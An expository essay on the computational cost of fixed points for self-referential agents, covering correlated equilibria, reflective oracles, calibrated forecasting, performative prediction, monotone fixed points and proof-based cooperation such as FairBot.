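Sometimes the average of the list is a fixed point. The quarter-turn (x, y) → (y, 1 − x) cycles through the four corners of the square, and their average is the fixed point at the centre. This works because the map is linear apart from a constant, so it sends the average of some points to the average of their images, and the images of the four corners are the same four corners.

For other maps the average can be wrong. For example, a program might draw two samples from a forecast that it will output 1 with probability x, and output 0 only if both samples are 1. It then outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². If the forecast is 0, the program outputs 1, and if the forecast is 1, it outputs 0, so iteration starting from either value alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The average forecast is 0.5, but given a forecast of 0.5 the program outputs 1 with probability 0.75. The only fixed point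 is (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Iteration moves away from it even when it starts nearby. From 0.6 it goes to 0.64, 0.590 and 0.651, and continues to get farther away.

The alternating forecasts still have no average bias, since the program outputs 1 on half of the days and the average forecast is 1/2. Suppose each forecast is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the program outputs 1 that day. Someone who buys one share every day can gain at most a dollar in total, because the gains and losses cancel as above. But someone who looks at the price first can buy at 0 and sell at 1, gaining a dollar every day. An agent that relies on the individual forecasts is therefore wrong every time, although its errors cancel in the long run.

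### Correlated equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced an equilibrium of this averaged kind, the correlated equilibrium, in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a publicly known distribution and tells each player only their own action. Whatever the mediator tells them, no player can gain on average by doing something else. If the mediator draws each player's action independently, the correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

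In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Each gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The mediator chooses with equal probability among the three combinations in which at least one driver swerves. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and prefers 7 to 6. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so swerving earns 4 on average and going straight earns 3.5. Both therefore obey, and each earns 5 on average. If they instead randomize independently in the game's mixed Nash equilibrium, each earns about 4.67 on average.

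For two players with n actions each, the unknowns are the n² probabilities p(a, b) with which the mediator draws each pair of actions. If A(a, b) is the first player's payoff, that player has no reason to replace a with a′ as long as

Σ_b p(a, b)(A(a, b) − A(a′, b)) ≥ 0.

There is one such condition for every a and a′, and there are similar ones for the second player. The payoffs are known numbers, so all the conditions are linear in the unknowns, and linear programming finds a solution in polynomial time. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy p(a, b) = x(a)y(b), which multiplies one unknown by another. For many-player games whose description is much shorter than their payoff table, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden gave a polynomial-time method for finding a correlated equilibrium in 2008. It requires each player to have only polynomially many actions, and expected payoffs to be quick to compute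 when players randomize independently.

Players can also reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator, by learning over many rounds. A player's swap regret is the most they could have gained per round by following some fixed replacement rule, such as "swerve whenever I went straight". If every player's swap regret is small, the record of play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, because players would gain little by disobeying a mediator who picked a past round at random and recommended the actions from that round.

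In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a method that keeps swap regret small by running a separate learning rule for each action a. Each rule outputs a distribution q_a over replacements for a. The player then uses probabilities p that the replacements leave unchanged, so that p = Σ_a p_a q_a. Finding p is also a fixed-point problem, but it is linear, so a computer can solve it as a system of n equations, one for each action.

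### Drawing all the oracle's answers together

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* applies the same idea to oracles. Such an oracle draws all its answers together from a joint distribution instead of answering each query independently. Any answer it might give to a query must be correct for the distribution of the other answers conditional on that answer. Agents who use such an oracle play a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium corresponds to some such oracle. The definition excludes queries whose correct answer depends on the oracle's answer to that same query, so it does not cover the liar machine.

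The post conjectures that approximate versions for finite lists of queries can be found in polynomial time. The conjecture is true under the conditions of Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method. Each query acts as a player in a game, where its actions are its possible answers and its payoffs are the quantities it compares. A suitable joint distribution is then exactly a correlated equilibrium of the game.

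A mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. A follow-up post, *Finding reflective oracle distributions using a Kakutani map*, shows that the map from a game's payoffs to its set of correlated equilibria satisfies the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Solutions therefore provably exist even when the payoffs depend on which equilibrium the agents play. But finding one is still a Kakutani problem, and may be as hard as any other.

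Agents who rely on a correlated equilibrium also need a common source of randomness. *Smart Contracts for Trustless Sampling of Correlated Equilibria* describes this source as a centralized, impartial oracle that tells each player only their own part of the draw. The game of chicken shows that independent random choices by the players can't replace it.

### When there are too many strategies to list

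Linear programming works for ordinary games because the input lists every action. But an agent that chooses between two options in each of n situations has 2ⁿ strategies, and one that chooses n numbers between 0 and 1 has infinitely many. In October 2026, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* proved that correlated equilibria can be as hard to find as Nash equilibria in games with this many strategies.

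The proof uses fixed sets. A finite set S is a fixed set of f if every point of S is a weighted average of the images f(x) of points x in S. The point in a one-point fixed set is a fixed point. The points of any cycle also form a fixed set, so {0, 1} is a fixed set of 1 − x², which swaps 0 and 1. This requirement is stricter than requiring the average displacement f(x) − x to be zero. If f sends every point to 1/2, the average displacement of 0 and 1 is zero, but neither point is a weighted average of their images, which are both 1/2.

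In McLennan and Tourky's game, Alice chooses a point x and wants to match Bob's point, while Bob wants to match f(x). A mediator can recommend a point to each of them. Alice's best reply is then the average of the points Bob may have received, given her recommendation. Bob's best reply is the average of f(x) over the points x that Alice may have received, given his. In a correlated equilibrium, both follow their recommendations, so each of Alice's points is an average of images under f, and together her points form a fixed set.

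The theorem limits the length of the list. For every exponent a there is an exponent b such that, in d dimensions, finding a fixed set with at most dᵃ points and an error of at most 1/dᵇ is PPAD-hard. The same holds for correlated equilibria in which the mediator chooses among at most dᵃ combinations of choices, even with two players whose payoffs are quadratic in their own choices. An algorithm that can only query the payoffs needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d, even if it is randomized.

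To see why a short list gives away a fixed point, replace f by

f_α(x) = (1 − α)x + αf(x),

which has the same fixed points but takes only a small step α of the way from x to f(x). Suppose k points form a cycle of f_α. They all lie within kα of one another, since each step has length at most α. If f stretches distances by at most a factor of L, the displacement f(x) − x is nearly the same at all of them, with differences of at most (L + 1)kα. But the displacements around a cycle add up to zero, so each must be at most (L + 1)kα. For 1 − x², L is 2, so with α = 0.01 every point in a cycle of at most two points moves by at most 0.06 under f.

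In a general fixed set, each point may be an average of many images, and the weights could be chosen so that the set stays spread out at one particular α. The proof therefore runs several copies of f side by side as a single function in more dimensions, each copy with a different α, so that a fixed set has to use the same weights in every copy. When the steps are tiny, each point is almost an average of other points in the set. If a point lies farthest in some direction, the points it averages must lie about equally far, so in some copy the points nearly coincide. Their displacements again average to almost zero, and f barely moves at least one of them. The number of copies needed grows only logarithmically with the number of points in the list. The argument with several scales came from the AI model Astra GPT-6.0, after the researchers had worked on the problem for most of a year.

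If the list may be longer, approximate fixed sets are easy to find by iterating f. Every point on the list after the first is the image of the point before it, so with 1/ε points the average error is at most ε. So the problem can be hard only for lists shorter than about 1/ε. Unless all of PPAD is easy, the theorem rules out any algorithm for correlated equilibria in these games that runs in time polynomial in d and the number of digits of accuracy, but it leaves open an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in d and 1/ε.

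Learning cannot provide such an algorithm. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) proves that any learning rule for these large strategy spaces may need exponentially many rounds in d to bring swap regret below 1/dᶜ, for some fixed c. This lower bound doesn't depend on any assumption about PPAD. The best general methods take a number of rounds exponential in 1/ε, so halving the error ε roughly squares that number, and the methods are practical only at coarse precision.

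Equilibria become easier to find if players consider fewer ways to deviate. Anagnostides and colleagues report polynomial-time algorithms for players who consider only replacement rules that are linear functions of the recommended strategy. The complexity of finding full correlated equilibria in games with a sequence of moves, such as poker, is still unknown. When strategy sets are general flat-sided regions and payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* proves hardness unconditionally only for exponentially small errors, again for lists of limited length. Its proof for errors of 1/Nᶜ, where N is the length of the game's description, assumes the PCP conjecture for PPAD, which an OpenAI model proved in September.

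### Calibrated forecasts without Brouwer

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. The alternating forecasts of 0 and 1 fail this test badly, even though they are unbiased on average. No deterministic forecaster can always pass it, because it might rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, like the output of the liar machine. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated whatever the weather.

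*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a simple method for forecasting yes-or-no events such as rain. For each permitted forecast c, the forecaster tracks the gap G(c), which is the number of rainy days after that forecast minus the number expected if the forecast were accurate. Suppose it rained on 6 of 10 days with a forecast of 40%, and on 4 of 10 days with a forecast of 50%. The gaps are then +2 and −1. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the average gap is zero.

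Let a be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Up to a small term, the sum of the squared gaps changes by twice G(c)(a − c), which on average is

(1/3) × 2 × (a − 0.4) − (2/3) × (a − 0.5) = 0.067.

The result doesn't depend on a and shrinks as the permitted forecasts get closer together. When the forecasts are multiples of 10%, a version of the method that uses average errors instead of total gaps guarantees a long-run calibration error of at most 5 percentage points.

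With more than two outcomes, Foster and Hart treat each day as a zero-sum game between the forecaster and the weather. If the forecaster knew the probability of each outcome, announcing those probabilities (rounded to a permitted forecast) would keep the errors from growing much. By the minimax theorem, a single randomized forecast therefore works about equally well against every outcome. Linear programming can find this forecast without Brouwer's theorem, but the program needs a variable for every permitted forecast, and the number of permitted forecasts grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

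### When others see the forecast first

Randomization protects the forecaster only if the outcome cannot depend on the forecast actually drawn. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls forecasts leaky if other agents see them before acting. An agent who sees the forecast and makes the event happen exactly when its announced probability is below 50% causes a calibration error of at least 50%, even if the forecaster randomizes.

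A weaker test, smooth calibration, combines nearby forecasts. Suppose it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. The forecaster is far from calibrated, but it passes the smooth test because it rained on 30% of all 300 days. Against the contrary agent, a forecaster can pass by alternating between 50.01% and 49.99%. Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can pass the smooth test against every agent, even one that sees each forecast before acting.

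Such a forecaster has to find fixed points. Suppose the outcome is g(c) when the forecast is c, for some continuous function g. On days when the forecast is close to c, the average outcome is close to g(c), so the forecaster passes the test only if most of its forecasts satisfy g(c) ≈ c. For the program that outputs 1 with probability 1 − c², alternating between 0 and 1 no longer works, because the test averages outcomes separately for days with forecasts near 0 and days with forecasts near 1. Most forecasts have to end up close to 0.618.

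The two kinds of calibration lead to different equilibria. When players choose best replies to randomized, classically calibrated forecasts, their average play approaches a correlated equilibrium. In Foster and Hart's 2021 paper, players all see the same deterministic forecast and respond to it with a continuous, approximately best reply. They are close to a Nash equilibrium in almost every period.

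### Computing an equilibrium with a forecaster

Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, turn this connection into a hardness result. Weak calibration is another continuous test. It divides the space of forecasts into small cells, splits each forecast among the corners of its cell, and measures the average error at each corner. Given a forecaster that passes this test and a two-player game, their algorithm works as follows:

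1. Ask the forecaster for a forecast of both players' actions.
2. Compute a smoothed best reply for each player, by averaging the best replies to all forecasts within a distance δ of this one.
3. Draw an action for each player from these replies and report the actions to the forecaster as the outcome.
4. After T rounds, pick one of the rounds at random, move its forecast to a nearby corner, and return the smoothed best replies to that corner.

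The average outcome after a forecast is the pair of smoothed best replies to it. If the forecaster is weakly calibrated, a typical forecast must therefore be close to the replies it causes, which makes those replies an approximate Nash equilibrium. A larger smoothing parameter δ makes the replies change more slowly between neighbouring forecasts, but it also makes them worse. For cells of width ε, Hazan and Kakade choose δ = ε^(1/3). With d actions per player and a calibration error of F, the algorithm then has a probability above 1/2 of returning an equilibrium with an error of at most 4F + 22dε^(1/3).

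A forecaster would give a randomized polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in PPAD if its total running time were polynomial in d and 1/ε and its calibration error shrank as a fixed power of ε. The difficulty comes from the number of possible outcomes. With only two outcomes, such as rain or no rain, the space of forecasts is an interval, and a sign change in the gaps is easy to find.

Hazan and Kakade left open whether ordinary calibration with many outcomes is also hard. According to *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, recent methods for reducing swap regret have led to efficient algorithms for high-dimensional calibration. Checking a forecaster's calibration can be hard even when making calibrated forecasts is easy. Qiao (2026) proves in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing how far a given predictor is from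 calibrated is NP-hard in general, though a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the distance to any fixed accuracy.

### Logical inductors as forecasters

A logical inductor's prices are deterministic forecasts that must pass continuous tests. For example, a trader can buy only when a price is near 30 cents, buying less as the price moves away. If sentences priced near 30 cents turn out true 60% of the time, this trader profits. The prices are also leaky, because traders respond to them and sentences can refer to them. It is therefore unsurprising, given Foster and Hart's results, that the market maker needs a Brouwer fixed point.

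Logical inductors that play a game against each other need not reach a Nash equilibrium. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* adapts the classical proof about calibrated players to show that their average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria if, in the limit, a player's own choice of action doesn't change its prediction of what the others will do. This condition fails if one player is powerful enough to predict the other's moves. The weaker player can then find that its best policy in matching pennies is to play the same side almost every day.

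The post also sketches, without a proof, how two inductors might settle into a pattern in the game of chicken. If early trading makes one go straight on even days and the other on odd days, each learns to swerve on the days the other goes straight. Neither then has a reason to change, and their average play is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Unlike Foster and Hart's players, the two inductors don't share a forecast or smooth their replies.

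*The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* proves that averaging the prices of two logical inductors does not always produce another logical inductor. Suppose the first inductor prices a series of sentences near 50 cents, because each sentence asserts that its own price in that market is below 50 cents. A second inductor, built so that even traders who take much longer to compute their trades can't exploit it, has time to compute the first one's prices. Its own prices therefore approach $1 for the true sentences and $0 for the false ones. The average is then near 75 cents for true sentences and 25 cents for false ones. A trader can exploit this average by buying above 50 cents and selling below it, gaining about 25 cents each time.

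## When can a self-referential agent avoid the cost?

The PPAD-hardness results let f be any function that a small circuit can compute. Functions that arise among agents often have more structure, which sometimes makes a fixed point easy to find. An agent can also rely on something weaker than a correct forecast, such as a record of kept promises, a sample or a proof.

### Weak feedback

Suppose a traffic app announces the share of drivers it expects to take a certain bridge. The higher the announced share x, the more drivers go another way. If the actual share is f(x) = 0.8 − 0.5x, the app can approach an accurate forecast by announcing the previous day's result each day. After a first forecast of 0, it announces 0.8, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, approaching the fixed point at about 0.533. Each step halves the remaining error.

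This f is a contraction, meaning that for some number c below 1, it maps any two points to points at most c times as far apart. A contraction has exactly one fixed point. After t steps of plain iteration, the error is at most cᵗ times the initial error, in any number of dimensions. Reducing the error by a factor of a million takes at most 20 steps for c = 0.5, 132 for c = 0.9 and 1,375 for c = 0.99. This bound grows like 1/(1 − c), and at c = 1 the method can fail. For example, the quarter-turn (x, y) → (y, 1 − x) preserves all distances, so iteration never gets closer to its fixed point.

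Halpern iteration, which dates from 1967, also works at c = 1. It mixes some of the starting point x₀ into every step:

xₜ₊₁ = x₀/(t + 2) + (1 − 1/(t + 2)) f(xₜ).

For the quarter-turn, the iteration goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1/2), then to (1/3, 2/3), and reaches the centre on the third step. If f never increases distances, the number of steps needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε.

That is still slow if the answer must have many digits. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries*, note that polynomially many evaluations of f are enough for contractions under all the usual measures of distance. That count excludes the computation between evaluations. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, point out that when distance means the largest difference in any coordinate and c may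 be extremely close to 1, a fast algorithm would also solve simple stochastic games. In these games, two players and chance move a token around a graph, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for solving them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for models whose use changes the data they predict. A bank's forecast of who will default, for example, affects the interest rates it charges and therefore who defaults. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it produces, which makes it a fixed point of retraining. Retraining is a contraction if

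ρ = Lβ/α

is below 1. Here L measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, β how quickly the slope of the training loss changes with the data and the model, and α how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The error shrinks by at least a factor of ρ in every round. At ρ = 1 retraining may never settle.

According to Anagnostides and colleagues, when ρ exceeds 1 the problem itself is hard, not just solving it by retraining. In their construction, the data is a single point z = g(x) and the loss is |x − z|²/2. The best model for z is then z itself, so retraining replaces x by g(x), and g can be any Brouwer function that keeps the models within their permitted range. To bring ρ close to 1, they let g move each point only a small fraction λ of the way to its image under a function T whose fixed points are hard to find, as in the proof about fixed sets. If T stretches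 distances by at most a factor of L, then ρ is at most 1 + λL. The smaller steps don't make the problem easier, because an error of λε for g corresponds to an error of ε for T.

The problem is PPAD-complete even when g is linear apart from a constant and ρ is at most 1 + ε/0.0147 (about 1.007 for ε = 0.0001), where ε is the permitted error. When ρ exceeds 1 by no more than a small multiple of ε, an algorithm that Jelena Diakonikolas published in 2025 still solves the problem in time polynomial in 1/ε. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove, without any assumption about PPAD, that an algorithm limited to retraining and observing the result needs a number of trials exponential in the number of parameters.

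Feedback among reflective agents is usually strong, because a tiny change in a forecast can switch the best action completely. A penalty can weaken this feedback, which in performative prediction means raising α, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful fixed points. In the liar machine, the penalty κ that smoothed the oracle's answers makes their update a contraction once κ is above 1. At κ = 2 the error halves in every step, but the answer probability stays between 1/4 and 3/4, so the oracle is wrong a quarter of the time even when a program is certain to output 1.

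A forecaster could instead look for the model with the lowest loss after the data have reacted, which is an optimization problem rather than a fixed-point problem. This optimization isn't generally easier. When people change their behaviour to get a favourable classification, finding the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a classifier that can't be improved by changing a single label is hard for PLS, a class of local search problems.

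### Opposed interests

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player can find a good strategy without forecasting the opponent at all. Take a version of matching pennies in which the second player pays the first $3 if both choose heads, $1 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. If the first player chooses heads with probability x, the average payment is 3x against heads and 1 − x against tails. The first player can therefore look for the largest v such that

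v ≤ 3x and v ≤ 1 − x.

This linear program has the solution x = 1/4 and v = 3/4. The second player solves a similar program to minimize the average payment, and also finds a probability of 1/4 and a payment of 75 cents. The two values always agree by John von Neumann's minimax theorem, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Neither player needs a correct forecast, because each player's guarantee holds whatever the other does.

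Zero-sum games lose this advantage when there are three players. Any two-player game can be turned into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. Three-player zero-sum games are therefore at least as hard to solve as general two-player games.

### Actions that reinforce one another

Suppose ten firms each choose a level of investment from 1 to n, and each wants to invest more when the others do. Their best replies form a monotone function, meaning that if some firms invest more, no firm's best reply goes down. Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that such functions have fixed points, even without continuity or probabilities. Economists call games of this kind supermodular. Matching pennies isn't supermodular, because one player wants to do the opposite of the other.

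The simplest method starts with every coordinate at its lowest value and applies f repeatedly. The coordinates can only rise, so the process must stop. According to *The Mystery Deepens* (2026), the number of evaluations for k coordinates is proportional to nk in the worst case, which is exponential in the number of digits of n.

In one dimension, bisection is much faster. If f doesn't lower the midpoint, then by monotonicity it maps the upper half to itself, so the upper half contains a fixed point; otherwise the lower half does. In k dimensions, one can hold one coordinate at its midpoint, solve the remaining problem recursively, and see which way f moves that coordinate. Each dimension multiplies the number of evaluations by about log n, for a total of about (log n)ᵏ.

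In October 2026 Chen and colleagues found a recursion that more than halves the number of dimensions at each level, at the cost of one factor of log n and a factor that depends on k. It needs at most about

5ᵏ (log n)^⌈log k⌉

evaluations, with logarithms to base 2. For ten coordinates and n = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and ignoring constant factors, this reduces the number of evaluations from 10³⁰ to about 10¹⁹. (For n = a million, plain iteration needs only about ten million evaluations and is still the best of the three.)

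Chen and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least about (log n)^(½⌈log k⌉) evaluations, even if it is randomized and the fixed point is unique. Monotone functions therefore need more than polynomially many evaluations, unlike contractions. The exact exponent of log n is known for a few small dimensions. It is 2 in four dimensions, and Zólomy (2026) proved in *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* that it is 3 in six dimensions for deterministic algorithms.

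These lower bounds don't apply to an algorithm that reads the circuit for f. In November 2026 Batziou and colleagues gave evidence that reading the circuit doesn't help enough. They start with a path of up to 2ⁿ vertices whose position counter increases at every step, and encode the search for its end as a nested binary search. An outer search guesses the vertex halfway along. If the guess is wrong, an inner search of the first half finds the right vertex and shows which way to correct it. If the guess is right, the inner search continues in the second half. Every level of nesting multiplies the number of dimensions, so they reduce the number of levels by guessing many checkpoints at once. The resulting monotone function has a description of length 2^(O(√n)).

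A polynomial-time algorithm for monotone functions would therefore find the end of the path in 2^(O(√n)) steps, far fewer than following the path step by step takes. This would contradict, for example, the assumption that LWE and iterated squaring are hard. Under a stronger assumption about iterated squaring and the Fiat–Shamir transformation, no algorithm for monotone functions runs in M^(o(log M)) steps, where M is the length of the function's description. As far as anyone knows, monotone functions are still easier than general ones, since finding their fixed points is in PPAD and nobody has shown it to be PPAD-hard.

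### Hypotheses that bid for control

A logical inductor needs a fixed point because its traders' orders respond to the prices. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, replace the market with an auction in which a bid is just a number. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each of its hypotheses is a program that recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. A round goes as follows:

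1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all of its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder makes the decision, and its bid becomes the agent's estimate of the reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, for example 1/(ni²) for hypothesis i in round n.

The agent only has to compare numbers to find the winner. Hypotheses that overestimate their rewards lose their wealth, but each one's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always regain enough to bid again. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so the agent's total overestimation is at most the sum of all allowances. After a million rounds that sum is about 24, so the average overestimation is at most about 0.000024 per round.

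Oesterheld and colleagues test the idea on a problem similar to the liar machine. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this situation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that correctly predicted its own choice would want to choose the other option. In the auction, the hypothesis "take A and expect 0.5" always predicts the reward correctly, while the agent gets 0 whenever a hypothesis that recommends B wins. The agent ends up taking A in almost every round, without ever predicting what it will choose.

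The auction adds very little computation. If the hypotheses need at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs on the order of g(t)q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as one likes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the factor q can't be removed entirely.

If an efficient program can find an option worth at least L in every round, the agent's long-run average reward is at least L. Reaching that average can take a very long time. Suppose a rival keeps winning with an honest bid of 0.5. With the allowance above, the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to accumulate more than 0.5, which it must do before it can win its first auction. Other allowances would change this number, but the theorem guarantees the average only in the limit.

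When several such agents play each other, they are no longer guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. Their play can converge to almost any pattern in which each player gets more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed action. This includes mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each agent cares only about the current round. In some games, this lower bound on payoffs is very weak. In matching pennies, if winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a fixed action guarantees only 0, while the Nash equilibrium gives each player 1/2 on average. Oesterheld and colleagues leave convergence to mixed equilibria as an open question. Their agents also don't assign probabilities to mathematical statements, so they lack the consistency between related statements that a logical inductor learns.

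### Simulations that stop at random

Skipping a simulation with a small probability ε stops the endless regress in matching pennies. The idea comes from Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), whose program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. This resembles tit-for-tat in a repeated game, with each simulation replacing the previous round.

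Suppose each player chooses between $1 for themselves and $3 for the other. Against Oesterheld's program, an opponent who cooperates with probability x earns

3(ε + (1 − ε)x) + (1 − x)

dollars on average. For ε = 0.01 that is $3 for always cooperating and $1.03 for always defecting, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. They run 99 simulations on average.

This method also finds a fixed point, but an easy one. If p and q are the two players' probabilities of cooperating, then p = ε + (1 − ε)q and q = ε + (1 − ε)p. The right-hand sides form a contraction with c = 1 − ε, so the only solution is p = q = 1. The simulation samples from this solution without calculating it. In ordinary matching pennies, with heads as the default move and ε = 0.01, the first player chooses heads with probability 0.505 and the second with probability 0.500, close to the equilibrium.

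The success in matching pennies is partly luck, because each program reacts to a single sampled move. In the version with payments of $3 and $1, both players would react the same way and still choose heads about half the time. The second player would then pay an average of about a dollar per game, although the linear program would limit the average to 75 cents.

Drawing more samples can keep the programs from ever finishing, for the same reason that adding a third player can. If every program starts two simulations, the probability s that the whole process ends satisfies s = ε + (1 − ε)s², and the relevant solution is s = ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.01, the programs finish only about 1% of the time.

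Cooper and colleagues ensure that programs simulating each other halt by giving them all one shared sequence of random numbers. Each program first reads a number T from this sequence, which limits the depth of the simulations. It then simulates all the players at every earlier stage, passing on a shortened sequence so that the simulated programs stop sooner. With n players, running every call separately takes (n + 1)ᵀ runs, or 4 × 10⁵⁹ for three players and T = 99. The average number of runs is then infinite for small ε, even though the process always ends. But the calls repeat the same inputs, so storing the results reduces the work to about nT runs.

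With shared randomness, these programs can reach any combination of average payoffs that is possible in the game and gives every player more than the others could limit them to. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation-based programs can't reach all the payoffs that programs comparing source code can.

### Acting on proofs

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for proofs about each other. FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate, although they seem to face the same regress as two programs that simulate each other. The reason is Löb's theorem, by which a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.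 If P is provable, each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves P.

More generally, the fixed-point theorem of provability logic says that a sentence that refers to itself only inside claims of the form "X is provable" has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence. Unlike Brouwer's theorem, it comes with an easy calculation. At level 0, every claim of the form "X is provable" counts as true. At each later level, "X is provable" counts as true only if X was true at all earlier levels. After some level the values stop changing, and these final values are correct.

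Two FairBots cooperate at level 0 and therefore at every level. Against a program that always defects, FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 on. A program that cooperates unless the axioms prove that it cooperates, which is a version of the liar paradox, defects at level 0 and cooperates from level 1 on. This is consistent because the program cooperates, but the axioms can't prove that it does. The calculation is short because each provability claim can switch from true to false only once, so with m such claims, the values settle after at most m + 1 levels.

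The gap between truth and proof that resolves the paradox also makes these agents miss winning moves. In matching pennies, suppose the first player chooses heads if it can prove that the second chooses heads, and the second chooses heads if it can prove that the first chooses tails. The levels give heads–heads, then heads–tails, then tails–tails forever. The second player loses every time. It would win by choosing heads, but it can't prove that the first player chooses tails.

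A real program can only search for proofs up to some length N. Andrew Critch proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of Löb's theorem still holds under such a limit, so two programs that search far enough still cooperate. But the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with N, and deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most N symbols is NP-complete. In general, searching for proofs is therefore at least as hard as finding a Brouwer fixed point. Barasz and colleagues mention that even the finite versions might need intractably long computations.

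An agent can need much less computation when the right proof is known in advance. In AXRP episode *49* (2026), an interview with Oesterheld, host Daniel Filan points out that two FairBots only need the proof of Löb's theorem, while simulators take longer the smaller ε is. Oesterheld suggests that a clever compiler could also shorten the simulations by recognizing the pattern and sampling their depth directly. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* uses Löb's theorem to show that a program of FairBot's type cooperates with Oesterheld's simulator.

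FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which gains it nothing. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent defects against unconditional defectors. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against unconditional cooperators. It isn't the best possible program of this kind, because any such program that defects against unconditional defectors also fails to cooperate with some sufficiently slow variant of FairBot.

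### Preparing for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, does not require an agent's hypotheses to describe the whole world. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, such as all those where an opponent chooses heads at least half the time. The agent picks the strategy with the highest worst-case expected payoff over the set. Its beliefs can be correct even if the opponent is too complex for it to predict, as long as the true distribution lies in the set.

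In the version of matching pennies with payments of $3 and $1, suppose the first player knows nothing about the second. Its set then contains every possible strategy, and maximizing its worst-case payment is the same linear program as before, which guarantees 75 cents. If it knows that the second player chooses heads at least half the time, it should always choose heads, which guarantees $1.50. Linear programming is enough for one decision and a set described by linear inequalities. Over many decisions the computation can be much larger, because a strategy must cover every possible history.

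The agent loses any assurance that it responds well to what the others actually do. In the game of chicken, where going straight can earn 0 and swerving earns at least 2, an agent that treats every opponent as possible always swerves. Two such agents get 6 each, although either could have got 7 by going straight. Against an opponent that always goes straight, such an agent gets 2 every round.

Narrower hypotheses, learned from experience, could improve on this. The forum post *infra bayesian haggling* expands a draft of Kosoy's and proposes a learning algorithm for repeated games. It presents the algorithm as a research direction and argues that the algorithm leads to outcomes in which no player could do better without another doing worse.

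## Which fixed point gets chosen, and what does choosing cost?

A correct forecast need not be the only correct forecast. The liar machine outputs the opposite of the oracle's answer about itself, which leaves the oracle just one consistent probability. Suppose a machine instead passes the answer on unchanged:

M = O(M, 1/2).

If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, M also outputs 1 with probability q. When q is above 1/2, the oracle must always answer 1, so q = 1. When q is below 1/2, it must always answer 0, so q = 0. When q is 1/2, either answer is allowed. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that the consistent probabilities are exactly 0, 1/2 and 1. The definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to prefer one of them.

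Prices can also have more than one approximate fixed point. The sentence "This sentence's price today is at least 50 cents" is false at a price of 2 cents and true at 98 cents, so both prices are nearly right.

### Agents who compute different fixed points

In the theory of reflective oracles, the agents don't have to choose a fixed point, because Fallenstein and colleagues give them all the same oracle. Each agent plays its part of whichever equilibrium that oracle encodes. Agents that have to compute their own oracles aren't guaranteed to play parts of the same equilibrium.

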